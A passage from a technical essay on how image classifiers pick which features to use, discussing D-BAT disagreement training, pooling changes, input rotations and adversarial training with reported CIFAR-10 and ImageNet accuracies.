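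| Rule that the true labels contradict | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule an MLP prefers | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| The rule a ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4 | 77.0 |

The first network in D-BAT learns whichever features its architecture is biased towards, and the second is trained to make different predictions on unlabelled images. This leads the second network to the true labels only if those labels also differ from the first network's predictions on these images. Changing the unlabelled images while keeping the training set fixed therefore reversed which architecture succeeded.

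In other tests, replacing the best combination of architecture and pre-training with the second best lowered scores by up to 20 points. Training more networks did not help. With the second-best architecture, D-BAT's best network scored 57.1 per cent on the bird photographs whether D-BAT trained two networks or five. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a set of nearly twice as many classifiers as there are test inputs can meet the diversity requirement even though none of them beats chance.

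Recent work also uses disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) treats images on which a network's heads disagree as likely outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads to classify clean images correctly while disagreeing on blurred ones, so it doesn't need a separate unlabelled collection. A system can refer a case to a person when the heads disagree, without anyone deciding which feature is correct.

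### Changing the architecture

The experiments on D(v) suggest that changing the pooling layers could change which features a network uses, since pooling merges frequencies and so favours some directions over others. Removing pooling made accuracy nearly equal across frequencies. This removes a preference but does not create one for the wanted feature.

Anti-aliased pooling is a milder change. Richard Zhang proposed it in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) to make predictions more stable when an image moves by a few pixels. His version of max-pooling takes the largest value in each window, then blurs these values before discarding any of them. He reported better accuracy on ImageNet and more stable predictions for several common architectures, but he did not test which of several features a network uses.

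The pooling theorem gives some idea of the effect on feature choice. The earlier example with eight values averaged each value with one neighbour. A stronger blur with the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 squares the factors for the energy that each frequency keeps. With the same signal and noise, the best possible accuracy changes as follows:

| Frequency of the label wave | Two-value average | Stronger blur |
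|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| 3 | 55.5% | 52.3% |

In this linear model, anti-aliasing strengthens the preference for low frequencies. That would help if the wanted feature were a broad shape, but not if it were a fine texture. In a real CNN, the layers before the pooling could change this effect. The work of Haider and colleagues (2025) suggests that a suitable set of filters could avoid losing information without blurring.

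Training the activation functions, as Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did, is a more direct way to change which feature a network uses, but it had only a partial effect and required knowing the desired feature in advance.

### Rotating the data

One could rotate the input so that the desired feature lies along a direction the architecture already prefers, instead of changing the architecture to suit the feature. A rotation loses no information, and the same rotation can be applied to every new image.

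In the earlier linear model, if the wanted signal has size 1, a competing signal has size 0.5, and the competing signal's direction has an eigenvalue in G four times as large, each signal supplies half of the output. Swapping the two directions would raise the wanted signal's share to 94 per cent.

Experiments support this for planted signals. Moving a linear signal to a low-index NAD made CNNs use it, and moving it to a high-index one made them ignore it. For photographs, the NAD experiments with classifiers tested only a harmful change, which reversed the order of the directions and reduced accuracy. Floros and colleagues (2026) found a helpful rotation for photographs, but for image generators rather than classifiers.

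The theory implies that a rotation could make a photograph classifier use a particular feature, but this has not yet been shown. To choose the rotation, someone has to know which direction in pixel space corresponds to the feature. The shape of a cow has no single direction, because the cow can stand anywhere in the picture. A rotation can also destroy the local patterns that convolution relies on.

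*Hold me tight!*, by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, reports that swapping low and high frequencies reduced a DenseNet-121's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.0 to 91.2 per cent and a ResNet-50's on ImageNet from 76.2 to 68.1 per cent. Part of the ImageNet loss may come from differences in training, because the researchers downloaded the original network and trained the one for the swapped data themselves.

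### Adversarial training

At each step, adversarial training perturbs the training images within a fixed distance to raise the loss, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their original labels. A network will keep making mistakes if it relies on features that these small changes can reverse, so training pushes it towards other features.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how adversarial training changes the decision boundary of a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10. The perturbations during training consisted almost entirely of low frequencies. Margins grew at all frequencies, but they grew most at high ones, where the perturbations had barely moved the training images.

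Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained an MLP on a synthetic dataset with an alternating feature. Moving each point by only 0.3 along the direction of a simpler feature made the MLP switch to that feature and largely ignore the alternating one. The margin along the alternating feature therefore changed greatly, although no point had moved in that direction. They conclude that adversarial training uses this sensitivity to make the network ignore some features.

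The experiment doesn't explain why the high-frequency margins in particular should grow. One possible reason is that the attack adapts to the network. A perturbation roughly follows the input gradient, so an attack with little high-frequency content suggests that the network is not steep at those frequencies. If it became steep there, the next perturbations would include those frequencies, and training would reduce the steepness. The possibility of high-frequency perturbations might then be enough to keep the network from using those features.

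Changing a few training images can also strongly affect the decision boundary near them. The researchers took a trained ResNet-18, replaced 100 of its training images with versions perturbed just enough to cross the boundary, kept the correct labels, and trained it a little more. Around those 100 images, the boundary moved much further away in the direction of the perturbation. It changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images, and test accuracy stayed at 90 per cent.

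#### The cost in accuracy

The table gives the percentage accuracies that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reported in 2020. The attacks could move an image by a distance of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

| Data and network | Ordinary training, clean images | Adversarial training, clean images | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 89.4 | 73.8 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 82.2 | 52.4 |
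| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.0 | 82.9 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 57.9 | 35.2 |

Making these networks robust lowered their ordinary accuracy by between 8 and 18 points. The researchers did not tune their training settings, so these figures are not the best the method could achieve, even at the time. The adversarially trained network of Crawford and colleagues (2026) scored 61.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, though under a different kind of attack.

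Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 networks adversarially on images with swapped frequencies, and allowed the attacker equivalent perturbations. Under attack, the three networks scored 35.6, 37.2 and 42.3 per cent, 12 to 15 points lower than on the original images. With ordinary training, the swap had lowered their accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. An architecture without preferred directions should have scored about the same on the original and swapped images. The arrangement of the input therefore seems to matter much more for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy, although better training settings might narrow the gap.

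Adversarial training selects features by how large a change is needed to reverse them, which may have little to do with whether people want the network to use them. Adding or removing violet ink in a photograph of a mole is a large, visible change, so a network could rely on the ink and still withstand every small perturbation. To remove that dependence, someone would have to notice the ink and supply images in which it does not predict the diagnosis.
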